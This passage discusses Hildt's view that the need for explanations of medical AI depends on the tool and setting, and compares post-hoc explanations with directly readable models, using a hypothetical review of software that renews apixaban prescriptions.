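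Hildt takes the intermediate position that the need for explanation varies with the tool and the setting, which fits the cases here better than either general rule. Highlighting on a mammogram is useful because a radiologist is there to look at it, while similar marks on a retinal photograph would do little for a family doctor who can't read one. To apply this position, a hospital needs to know which differences matter. Two practical questions are whether anyone will see the explanation in time to change the decision, and whether that person knows enough to judge it.

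Hildt also distinguishes explanations that a second method adds afterwards from models that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Readable models have an advantage when nobody reviews each decision, because people can check them in advance. If Utah's medical board could read the complete rule for renewing apixaban, it could see before launch whether the software ever renews the drug without a recent kidney test. A complex model might be more accurate, but the board would have to weigh that gain against the risk of a fault it could discover only by testing or after a patient was harmed.
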